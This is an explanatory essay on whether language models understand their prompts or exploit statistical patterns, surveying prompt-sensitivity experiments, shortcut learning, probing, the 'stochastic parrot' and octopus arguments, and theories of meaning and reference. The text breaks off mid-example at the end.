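# Do language models understand their prompts, or exploit statistical patterns in them?

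## Prompts, probes and what "understanding" can mean

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A user types a request, called a prompt, in ordinary language. The reply usually fits the request, but researchers disagree about whether the model understood it. Some argue that the model relies on statistical patterns in wording, which it can learn without knowing what the words mean. Others argue that a network could not predict text this well without learning meaning, or something that serves some of the same functions.

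A model's answers alone do not show whether it understood the prompt. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested how often a model named T0++ could tell whether one sentence implied another. It was right 78% of the time both when the prompt contained a sensible question about each pair ("Are we justified in saying ...?") and when the question was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so anyone who took the grammar question literally would have said yes every time. The model's answers instead tracked implication, which that prompt never mentioned, so the instruction could not have been the reason for its accuracy.

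### How models learn to answer

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training comes first and, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it, uses trillions of tokens of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

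L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the model's parameters. Some older models, such as BERT, instead learned to fill in hidden words within a sentence. The formula rewards only prediction. A model fresh from pre-training may therefore continue a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

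In instruction tuning, developers train the model further after pretraining, using pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it does what the user requests instead of merely extending the text. T0++ is an early example. Its developers tuned it on more than 60 datasets rewritten as prompts, using hundreds of hand-written wordings.

A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The training problems often come from mathematics or programming, where a program can check whether a result is correct. The model produces several attempts, the checker scores each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. When the checker scores only the final result, an attempt that reaches the right answer by luck or by a roundabout route scores as high as one with sound reasoning. OpenAI released the first widely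 known reasoning model, o1, in 2024, so all the models Webson and Pavlick tested predate this technique.

### From a test item to a prompt

Webson and Pavlick used natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They begin their paper with an item from Recognizing Textual Entailment, a set of expert-labelled pairs. The premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet," and the hypothesis is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq." The premise contradicts the hypothesis, so it does not imply it.

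Suppose a person sees these two sentences, has to answer 0 or 1, and gets a reward for the correct digit, but hasn't been told what the digits mean. A 1 might mean that the sentences share a topic, that the first is longer, or that both are true. The person would need many rounds of trial and error to work out what earns the reward. Researchers used to put models in much the same position. They added an output for each label to a pre-trained network and trained it on labelled pairs, about 2,500 in this dataset, until the outputs matched the labels.

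A person shown the same item with the question "Given the premise, is it definitely correct that weapons of mass destruction were found?" needs no trials, because the question specifies the task. A prompt template is the fixed wording that an experimenter places around every item. A typical template is "Suppose [premise] Can we infer that [hypothesis]?", and the experimenter fills in the two slots for each pair.

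The experimenter still needs a way to read the answer, since the network's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual method in this line of research is to pick target words, such as "yes" for "implies" and "no" for "does not imply", and to compare only those. The answer counts as "yes" if

P("yes" | prompt) > P("no" | prompt)

and as "no" if the inequality runs the other way. On the weapons item a model might give 3% to "no", 1% to "yes" and the remaining 96% to other words, and it would still score as correct. This can be an advantage. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model without instruction tuning may be unable to reply in the required format and yet show the relevant ability in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. But the pairing of words with labels is the experimenter's choice. "True" and "false" would do as well in principle, and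 so would "cat" and "dog", provided the model has some way to learn which is which. With current chat models, experimenters often let the model write a full reply and extract the answer from that.

A zero-shot test gives the model no worked examples of the task, and a few-shot test gives it a handful. T0++'s 78% scores were zero-shot, and its developers had also kept NLI data out of its instruction tuning. "Few-shot" covers two different procedures. For GPT-3, the largest model in their study, Webson and Pavlick put the examples in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. For smaller models, they trained the parameters further on the examples, using between 4 and 256 in most runs.

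### Shortcuts and diagnostic tests

A network may correctly answer "no" on the weapons item because it has learned what negation does to a claim, or because it has learned that premises containing the word "no" usually carry the label "does not imply". The second would be a shortcut, a regularity that gives right answers on familiar data but is not what the test's designers want to measure.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned location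 rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. More tests with the same layout could not have shown which of the three rules the network was using. Nothing in the training pictures makes shape the correct rule; people expect it because they know what stars and moons are. Calling a rule a shortcut therefore describes what the designers wanted as well as what the network learned.

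A diagnostic test is a set of questions built so that a shortcut and the intended ability give different answers. To detect whether a model links the word "no" in a premise with the answer "does not imply", one could pair the premise "There is no doubt that the inspectors found the weapons" with the hypothesis "The inspectors found the weapons." The premise does imply the hypothesis, but the shortcut gives the opposite answer. One such item proves little, because a blind guess is right half the time, so researchers write hundreds of them. A good score rules out the targeted shortcut, but the model may still be using another one that nobody thought of.

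A test item can be absent from the training data without being new in any useful sense. Benchmark makers often split one collection at random into training and test items, so both sets share whatever regularities the collection has. For this debate, a new input is one that differs from the training and test data in a way that could make a shortcut fail. Sometimes test items also appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination. This is hard to rule out when the data come from the whole web and companies do not disclose their sources. A single copy of a benchmark in the pre-training text can be enough to raise the score, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

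### Probes, and two meanings of "probing"

Barez and colleagues also note that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other full of shortcuts. This is a reason to examine a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token, layer by layer, between the prompt and the answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these states, such as a word's grammatical role. The researcher runs sentences through the model, records the internal states, labels each word by hand as a noun, a verb and so on, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from the states. If it succeeds on words it has not seen, the states carry information about grammar.

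Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains why a successful probe shows less than it first appears to. The classifier may have learned the task with little help from the model, so careful studies also report probe selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on arbitrary labels. The model may also hold information that it never uses. For example, a probe might recover from the internal states that the weapons premise contradicts its hypothesis, even though the model answered "no" because the word "no" was present. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the internal states and see whether the answer changes.

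In this literature, "probing" and "diagnostic" can each refer either to applying a classifier to a model's internal states or to giving the model questions through its ordinary input. *Probing the Probing Paradigm (2020)* uses "probing" for the classifier method, gives "diagnostic classification" as another name for it, and reserves "challenge tests" for specially constructed questions. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking (2022)*, a thesis on how models keep track of people and objects, has "probing tasks" that use no classifier. In these, a language model trained on chess games receives the moves so far and the square from which the next piece moves, and has to predict where the piece lands. The clearest usage keeps "probe" for the classifier and "diagnostic test" for the questions.

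### Three senses of "understanding"

People who argue about whether models understand are often arguing about different things. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models (2022)* divides the dispute into separate questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in a system that has only learned associations between words? Do such systems build something like people's concept-based mental models, even without physical experience? If not, could enormous systems of statistical correlations still produce abilities equivalent to understanding in practice? A person can consistently answer yes to all three, because each uses a different sense of "understanding".

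**Responsive understanding** is a matter of behaviour. A system has it to the extent that its answers change when the meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording does. On the weapons item, rewording the premise as "Nobody has yet found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq" should leave the answer at "no", while deleting "No" and "yet" from the original premise should change it to "yes". The answers should also change when the instruction asks about grammar instead of implication. T0++ did badly on this test with the grammar prompt, regardless of how well it handled the sentences themselves.

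Diagnostic tests and reworded prompts provide the evidence about responsive understanding, and researchers can run them on any model, including those whose internal states a company keeps private. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the results can mislead, since a model may answer correctly from memory or a surface cue, or incorrectly because the format is awkward. Similarly, Webson and Pavlick point out that people can understand an instruction but find the task too hard or ignore what they were told.

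**Representational understanding** requires internal states that stand for what the words in a prompt are about and that drive the output. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a result from 2024, when researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared when text in several languages named the bridge or only described it, and also in response to pictures. It reached full strength only for that bridge, not for bridges or landmarks in general. This evidence was correlational, but the researchers then forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, and when a user asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz consider this last step the important one because it shows that the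 pattern helps cause the model's answers.

Interventions of this kind, known as steering, usually replace an internal state h with h + αv, where v is a direction in the space of such states and α sets the strength of the push. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of how the model works, since one push may disturb several things at once and a direction found on one task may fail on another. Probes alone are weaker evidence, and test scores weaker still. *Understanding Large Language Models (2026)* observes that on accounts of this type a model may lack understanding if it has no satisfactory internal representations, and a high score does not show that it has them. T0++'s score of 78% therefore leaves the question open. The model may have had internal states for weapons, Iraq and negation without using the instruction. Van Duijn and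 colleagues describe causal evidence about linguistic understanding as sparse, and note that gathering it requires access to a model's parameters, which mostly restricts such work to small models and narrow tasks.

**Human understanding** involves experience and a connection between words and the world, as when someone who has crossed a bridge reads about one. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the brain's language areas build only a shallow meaning, based on how people use words. These areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. Deep understanding, they propose, requires other regions to take over, build a model of the scene, with its places, objects and minds, and connect it with what the person has seen and done. They present this as a hypothesis and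 concede that some earlier findings linking language to perception and movement have failed to replicate. They name GPT-2, a 2019 model, as one of the clearest examples of a system that has processed language only shallowly. People often process language shallowly too, for instance when half-listening to a spouse complain about the day.

No score on a language test can establish that a model has human understanding, because part of the disagreement is over whether understanding requires experience, which is a philosophical question. Facts about brains are relevant to it, as is what a model has had contact with besides text. Many current models take in images, and some write code, run it and receive the error message when it fails. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the objection that models have no contact with the world, but they know of no study that has tested whether acting in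 the world changes how a model represents the meanings of words.

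## The case that models match patterns without understanding

By 2020, the language model BERT had set records on several tests of reading and reasoning, and researchers and journalists had begun to describe such models as understanding text. That year, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller disputed this description in a widely cited paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They accepted the scores but argued that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn what text means, however much of it the model gets.

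### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller start by defining form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, sounds, or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and treat it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to get across by using e. When someone says "Please open the window," the intent concerns an actual window, and understanding the request means getting from e to i. Bender and Koller also recognise a standing meaning that an expression keeps across uses, but they hold that this too needs a connection to the world, since otherwise nothing would make a sentence true or false.

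They then turn to the training data, which contains expressions but not the intents behind them. It includes the request about the window, for example, but not the window itself or the speaker's wish for fresh air. The training objective rewards the model only for predicting the next token. They conclude that the model cannot learn meaning, because nobody can work out a relation between two things after seeing only one of them.

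The argument consists of three claims: that meaning connects language to something else, that the training data contain only form, and that form alone does not reveal the connection. None of them is about how well a model performs. Bender and Koller used a thought experiment to explain why a model might perform well anyway, and where they expected it to fail.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

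While A and O exchange small talk, A notices nothing wrong. Later A invents a catapult for throwing coconuts, sends B the instructions and asks how it works out. O has seen B respond warmly to earlier news, so it can send back something like "Great idea!" But it cannot build the catapult or work out what would happen if someone did, because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" stand for. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence, and O cannot give a useful reply.

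The story supports two separate points. The first is that the small talk succeeds because A reads O's messages as if a person had written them, and so supplies the meaning herself. Critics of language models often generalise this point. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises their position as the claim that a system without a connection to the world has internal states that gain meaning only from the perspective of an outside interpreter. The second point is a prediction that O will eventually fail because it lacks this connection, once the conversation reaches a situation that past messages do not cover.

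The prediction has held up poorly. Current chat models give usable advice about bears and sticks, and can explain how to build a small catapult. A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that the web is full of text about bears and catapults, whereas O had only two people's messages to learn from. But then O may have failed because it had too little text, not because text is the wrong kind of evidence. Better models do not refute the point that A supplies the meaning, because that point does not depend on any failure.

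### What "stochastic parrot" claimed

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of their paper is about the social risks of large models, such as biased and undocumented training data. They use the phrase when explaining why people take a model's output for meaningful text. They write that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random, and refers to the way a model chooses each next word partly by chance, according to those probabilities.

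Bender, Gebru and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 continuing a prompt about a Russian mercenary group. The model kept to a question-and-answer format and produced a detailed career history for the group's leader. The researchers call such text "seemingly coherent" because, in their account, coherence depends on the reader. People make sense of one another's words by working out what the speaker believes and intends and what knowledge they share. Even with a stranger's writing, they form a rough picture of the author. They do the same with a model's output, although it has no author to picture.

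The passage denies that the text expresses a communicative intent or rests on any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. The reason it gives is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine has no ability to do so. This is a fair reason to doubt that the model has intents, but a weaker reason to deny that it represents the world, because a network might develop such a representation just because it helps predict text. Whether networks do this is an empirical question.

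The parrot passage is also mainly about the text a model produces, not the prompts it receives. A prompt usually has an author with a real intent, and a system could, at least in principle, work out what that author wants while having nothing of its own to say. The claim that nobody means anything by the model's reply does not rule this out, but Bender and Koller address it by arguing that a model cannot infer the user's intent from the user's words.

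Developers have changed how they train models since 2021, and some critics think the label no longer fits. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), an article in the magazine The Argument, points out that the phrase described models fresh from pre-training, when further training for specific tasks was still new. Current versions of ChatGPT and Gemini behave very differently because their training continues after pre-training.

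Bender has not narrowed her claim in response to these changes. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA used simple rules to turn statements into questions, so "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Bender accepts that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex and extract their patterns from text instead of following hand-written rules. But she writes that, at a fundamental level, they too are "only manipulating linguistic form", and that users imagine a mind behind the words for the same reason they did in 1966.

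The ELIZA comparison is good evidence that people attribute understanding too readily, so a user's impression of being understood is weak evidence that a model understands. The comparison does not show how a current model produces its answers. Anyone could read ELIZA's few rules and see that none of them dealt with meaning, but nobody can read a large network's parameters that way.

### Shortcuts as a rival explanation

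Bender, Gebru and colleagues give a second argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. They say that models show no language understanding on tests designed to measure it, because careful changes to the test data can remove the accidental cues the models had been using. The later section on cues in test data describes such experiments. The reasoning is that people credit a model with understanding to explain its correct answers, so if a cue explains those answers, and the model answers incorrectly once the cue is removed, there is no need to credit it with understanding.

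This argument is independent of the one about form. It could apply to a robot with cameras and hands, if the robot used cues to pass its tests. And a text-only model could pass every diagnostic test and still, by Bender and Koller's definition, have learned no meaning. T0++'s score with the irrelevant grammar question is the kind of evidence that supports this argument, because it rules out one explanation of the model's success.

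The experiments limit how general the argument can be, since each one covers particular models on a particular test. The 2021 paper made a claim about language models in general based on work from the time of BERT. A model may use a cue on one test and a better method on another, just as people who sometimes read shallowly can also read well. To show that understanding explains none of a model's successes, a critic would have to find a shortcut behind each one, which gets harder as the successes become more varied.

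Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) raised a similar concern in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, soon after the parrot paper appeared. They agreed that the best models of the day lapsed into incoherence that made them look like stochastic parrots, and asked whether this was an inherent limit or only due to the state of the technology. They found no definitive reason to think that future models could not understand language, and no assurance that they would, and concluded that scepticism about those models "may be premature".

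Bender's 2026 article puts the burden of proof on those who claim that models understand. Companies infer abilities such as reasoning from scores on finite sets of questions, and she considers these claims unsupported without a theory of how the system, as built, produces the right outputs. Her alternative hypothesis is that the system models the distribution of word forms while its testers interpret the results as reasoning. Her demand for evidence is reasonable, but her hypothesis is incomplete as an explanation, because any network that predicts text well models this distribution, whatever it computes along the way. A shortcut explanation is more informative because it identifies the cue the model relies on, which lets researchers predict which questions the model will get wrong.

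In one of Bender's own examples, a translator has to put "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French and must decide who "they" are, because the French pronoun depends on it. "They" most likely means the police, but it would most likely mean the protestors if "feared" were changed to "advocated". Bender says that surface patterns can approximate the right choice, but that the general case requires understanding the text and knowing something about society. Even a long run of correct translations could therefore come from either understanding or a very good approximation.

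### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block had already described the most extreme case of this problem in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea, associated with Alan Turing, that a machine should count as intelligent if it can converse as well as a person. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types an opening line, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with that line, picks one and prints its second line. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

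The machine would pass any conversational test of that length, including every diagnostic test, because the list also contains sensible replies to reworded and altered questions. It would have perfect responsive understanding, in the previous section's terms. Yet it only looks up replies, and any intelligence they display is that of the programmers who wrote the list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so two systems could behave identically for the whole hour and only one of them be intelligent.

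Nobody could build the machine. Even if conversations were only 100 words long and just ten words made sense at each point, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, but he needed the machine only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

A language model cannot work like Block's machine, which stores a reply to every possible conversation, because even a trillion (10¹²) parameters are far too few. The model has to compute most of its replies from something more compact, which could be a representation of what the words are about or a very large collection of partial shortcuts. Good replies are some evidence of such a representation, since shortcuts tend to fail on unusual questions, but as Block's machine illustrates, even perfect replies would not prove it.

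### Training data with more than form in them

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text paired with something else, such as pictures, to the extent that the additional data represent what speakers intend. Their argument is about training on form alone and does not rule out machine understanding in general. Many current models train on images as well as text, so for these models the claim that the data contain only form is false as stated.

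Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training used for reasoning models, raises the same issue. Gyges attacks the form-only claim on this basis in the blog post *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, arguing that models trained this way have access to meaning by the standard Bender and Koller set when they wrote of "partial grounding". Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and a checker runs the model's attempt and scores it. The score depends on what the program does, not just on which words tend to follow which, so the learner in the code-book comparison now sees a small part of the missing column.

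It is a small part, though, because a score shows little beyond whether an attempt worked, and the tasks with automatic checkers are mostly in mathematics and programming. Learning that a sorting program works may ground the word "sort", but not the word "coconut". Instruction tuning adds even less to this debate, because its examples are also text. The Argument is right that later training changed how models behave, but that change alone does not show that the training supplied anything besides form.

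### What a learner can recover from text

The claim that form cannot reveal meaning can also be tested mathematically. Bender and Koller had applied their argument to programming languages, imagining a model that reads a huge amount of source code without ever seeing a program run. To understand the code, the model would have to be able to tell what a program outputs, and they argued that nothing in the code specifies how a computer should execute it. One reply is that programmers write tests into their code. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" checks that x equals 3, and programmers usually write checks that pass. From enough of these, a learner might work out that "=" stores a value.

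Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could get from such assertions. They gave it a generous position. It may ask, for any two expressions e and e′ and any surrounding text κ, whether the two have the same value there:

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ ?

The learner uses the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot make queries, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If it can always do this, the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

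Merrill and colleagues proved that this is possible for any language in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Integer arithmetic is an example, since 2+6 is 8 in every formula. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each equals "2+6", and records the position of the first that does. It gets the same position for "8" and "4+4", so the second program only needs to compare positions. The method is far too slow to be practical, but it shows that evidence from text can be enough to determine which expressions have the same meaning.

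In many languages, an expression's value depends on context, as with a variable in a program or a pronoun in English. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of such languages in which every learner fails on at least one. In each language, a short program returns whether a number n is smaller than a constant M. The text can contain any n, but M's value is fixed outside it, and in one of the languages M is infinite. Suppose a learner has tested every n up to a million and the program has returned "true" each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. If the learner stops there, it must use the same representation for both languages, although they give different results for every larger n. Testing more numbers doesn't solve the problem, because M could still be finite but larger than any number tested.

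The positive result contradicts the strongest reading of Bender and Koller, that text can reveal nothing about meaning. The negative result supports a weaker reading, that text cannot always reveal everything about meaning, but it would also apply to a person who could ask only the same questions. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than code. Their model leaves out the situation in which people speak, so the value of "the dog" has to come from the surrounding text alone.

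In a later proof about ordinary sentences, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen assumed that writers try to be truthful and avoid repeating themselves. Such writers would rarely follow "The inspectors found nothing" with "The inspectors found no weapons", because the first sentence already implies the second. Implication therefore affects which sentences appear together, so if a model predicted text perfectly, one could use its probabilities to work out which sentences imply which.

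Real writers repeat themselves more than this theory assumes. Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied a similar test to actual models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) and could detect implication well above chance, but the relationship was opposite to the one the theory predicted. They suggested that people often restate things to explain them. So text does carry information about implication, and models pick up some of it, but the original account of how that information gets into text was wrong.

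All these results concern relations between expressions. In the arithmetic example, the learner learns that "2+6" and "8" belong together, but it writes down only a position in a list, and nothing connects that position with the number eight. Bender and Koller can therefore accept the proofs and still say that the learner has not learned what any expression stands for.

### Whether a model's words can refer

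Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen take up this remaining point in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on a philosophical tradition, started by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, in which the contents of a speaker's head do not settle what a word refers to. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community whose use of the word was connected to those trees. Similarly, people can refer to a historical figure about whom they believe almost nothing true, as long as their use of the name goes back through other speakers to that person.

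On this view, a model's lack of contact with trees does not by itself stop its word "elm" from referring to elms. The model learned from text by people whose words already referred to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough. They mainly dispute Bender and Koller's description of the training data, not their definition of meaning. A string of letters with the right history is more than form, just as a signature differs from an identical scribble made by accident. Putnam gave a similar example of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has not depicted Churchill, because nothing connects its path with him.

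It is unclear whether a model belongs to the community in the right way. On Kripke's account, someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. If reference requires such an intention, the question is again whether models have intentions, which Bender and her co-authors deny. If it requires only that a model's use of a word depends systematically on the community's use, models probably do refer to things.

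A model's words could refer to things without the model understanding much. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression carries from one context to another, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends by it on an occasion. "It's cold in here" is a statement about temperature, but the speaker may want somebody to close the window. A model whose words refer might have the first kind of meaning and still miss the second. Reference also doesn't require being able to identify the thing referred to. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms even though he would have been no help in finding one. Similarly, the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts, and the octopus would still have no idea what to load into the catapult.

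## The case that models understand, and the views in between

Bender asks for evidence that models understand language. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan argues that models already provide it by using language proficiently, because linguistic competence consists in using language.

### Competence as use

Lupyan was partly answering Murphy and colleagues (2025), who concluded that ChatGPT lacks "fundamental principles of linguistic structure". In one test, they asked it to draw a tree diagram of a nested sentence in the style of a particular theory of grammar. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old cannot draw such a tree either, yet is a highly competent speaker. "What counts is use!" he writes. People use language to work out what others think, coordinate with them and persuade them, none of which requires a theory of syntax.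 He also cites a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen in which models passed the Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversations.

Linguists have long considered the ability to tell grammar from meaning especially important. People show it when they accept "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical. Lupyan tested this ability informally by asking people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible. Participants then rated the results, which included "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", and guessed who had written each one. He found no reliable difference between the two sets on either measure. Models that had only been pre-trained could write an implausible sentence, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write a truly meaningless one. The skill seems to appear after instruction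 tuning, even on a small dataset with no grammar judgements. If so, pre-training probably supplied most of the knowledge, and tuning enabled the models to use it when asked.

Lupyan has a good case against anyone who makes competence depend on drawing trees. His argument that calling models parrots insults ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is weaker. It seems to assume that so many people could not be wrong about what they are talking to, but ELIZA's users were. Block's imaginary machine, which would use language flawlessly by looking up replies, is also a problem for him. His own list of the uses of language includes getting people to act in one's interests. Models can persuade people, but Bender disputes, among other things, that they have interests or intentions behind their words.

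### From strings to structure

Many critics don't wait for evidence about use, because they think a system trained on sequences of words could not have learned a language in the first place. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply to 25 commentaries on an earlier article of theirs and find the same argument behind many of the objections. They call it the String Statistics Strawman, a string being a sequence of words or characters. It has four steps:

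1. Language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like the older Markov models, are statistical models trained on the surface statistics of strings.
3. Linguists have known since Noam Chomsky's work of 1957 that surface statistics are not enough to characterise language in the sense of step 1.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in that sense.

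A Markov model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts. With a memory of two words, the calculation is

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

Such a model fails on Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers hear it as grammatical and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", as a jumble. But in 1957 neither had appeared in ordinary text, so both had counts of zero and the model could not distinguish them.

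Futrell and Mahowald accept that Markov models fail in this way. They say the conclusion doesn't follow from steps 2 and 3, because the argument treats "trained on strings" as if it meant "can only represent strings". Children learn to speak from sounds, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. The best way for a learner to predict strings may be to work out the structure that produced them.

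A probabilistic grammar shows that there is no conflict between structure and statistics. One of its rules might say that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another that a noun phrase can contain a clause, as in "the boy who is smiling". Each rule has a probability. The probability of a sentence s is then

P(s) = Σₜ Πᵣ P(r)

where t runs over the trees that yield s, and r over the rules used in each tree. The grammar assigns probabilities to strings, just as a language model does, and it is hierarchical throughout. Researchers have also built programs that learn such grammars from strings alone.

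Some networks have failed to learn this kind of structure. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" McCoy and colleagues (2018) found that recurrent networks, an older design, learned a rule like this, based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule, based on clause structure, so the data had not ruled it out.

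Futrell and Mahowald also gave current models one of the harder items from Murphy and colleagues' study. In it, "glart" is both a noun for a group of aliens and a verb meaning "to please", and the model must judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the test's designers wanted, and added that the answer might change if "glart" arranged its subject and object differently from English "please". Futrell and Mahowald do not recommend testing models with single prompts, and they concede that models' internal analyses of sentences are sometimes wrong. Still, after long and coherent conversations with the best models, they find it hard to maintain that these models do not understand language at all.

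Their argument about strings works better for grammar than for meaning, because grammatical structure is hidden in the strings and a good enough learner can recover it. Bender and Koller objected that meaning is a relation to something outside the strings. The comparison with children is less helpful here, because a child who hears "dog" often sees one too. Anyone who thinks a text-trained model has learned meanings therefore needs a different account of meaning.

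### Meaning as relations between concepts

People who argue that language models understand most often use an account from *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). In it, Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word's meaning depends mainly on its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. Philosophers had defended versions of this idea long before language models existed.

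Their main example is "postage stamp". Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, and a barcode already serves as one. Nobody who knows the term has considered all the things it could apply to. People know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. The concept depends on those of payment, letters and delivery, and it changes when they do. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Other expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine" or "aphid-sized accordion", have meaning without referring to anything.

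If this is right, finding out whether a model's words have meaning requires examining how its internal states relate to each other. Looking at its training data cannot settle the question. Piantadosi and Hill think that text is a good source for these relations because human concepts produced it. An astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them, and a learner might similarly work out how people's concepts fit together from what people write. *How important is language for human-like intelligence* (2026), by Lupyan and colleagues, extends this to knowledge of the world. Languages contain abstractions that whole cultures have refined, so a powerful enough learner exposed to language also acquires a compressed model of the world.

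Some evidence suggests that models pick up such relations. Grand and colleagues (2022) found that word representations learned from text place animals and objects along scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous, in line with human ratings. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that a model trained on text had recovered much of the pattern of similarity between colours without seeing any. But similarity is only part of a conceptual role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to what follows from what and to how concepts combine. A model could place "stamp" close to "letter" and still not infer that an unstamped letter may not arrive.

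Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant for others. On this account, understanding a word is a matter of degree, and they do not claim that models have everything people have. The octopus in Bender and Koller's story lacks part of the role of "coconut", including what coconuts look like. But people before modern chemistry also lacked part of the role of "water", since they did not know that it was H₂O, and their word still had meaning.

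### What relations leave open

The standard objection is that a web of relations, however rich, does not determine what any of its parts stand for. A small example from logic makes this precise. Suppose a system contains two symbols, P and Q, and an operation ∗ with these rules:

P ∗ P = P, P ∗ Q = Q, Q ∗ P = Q, Q ∗ Q = Q

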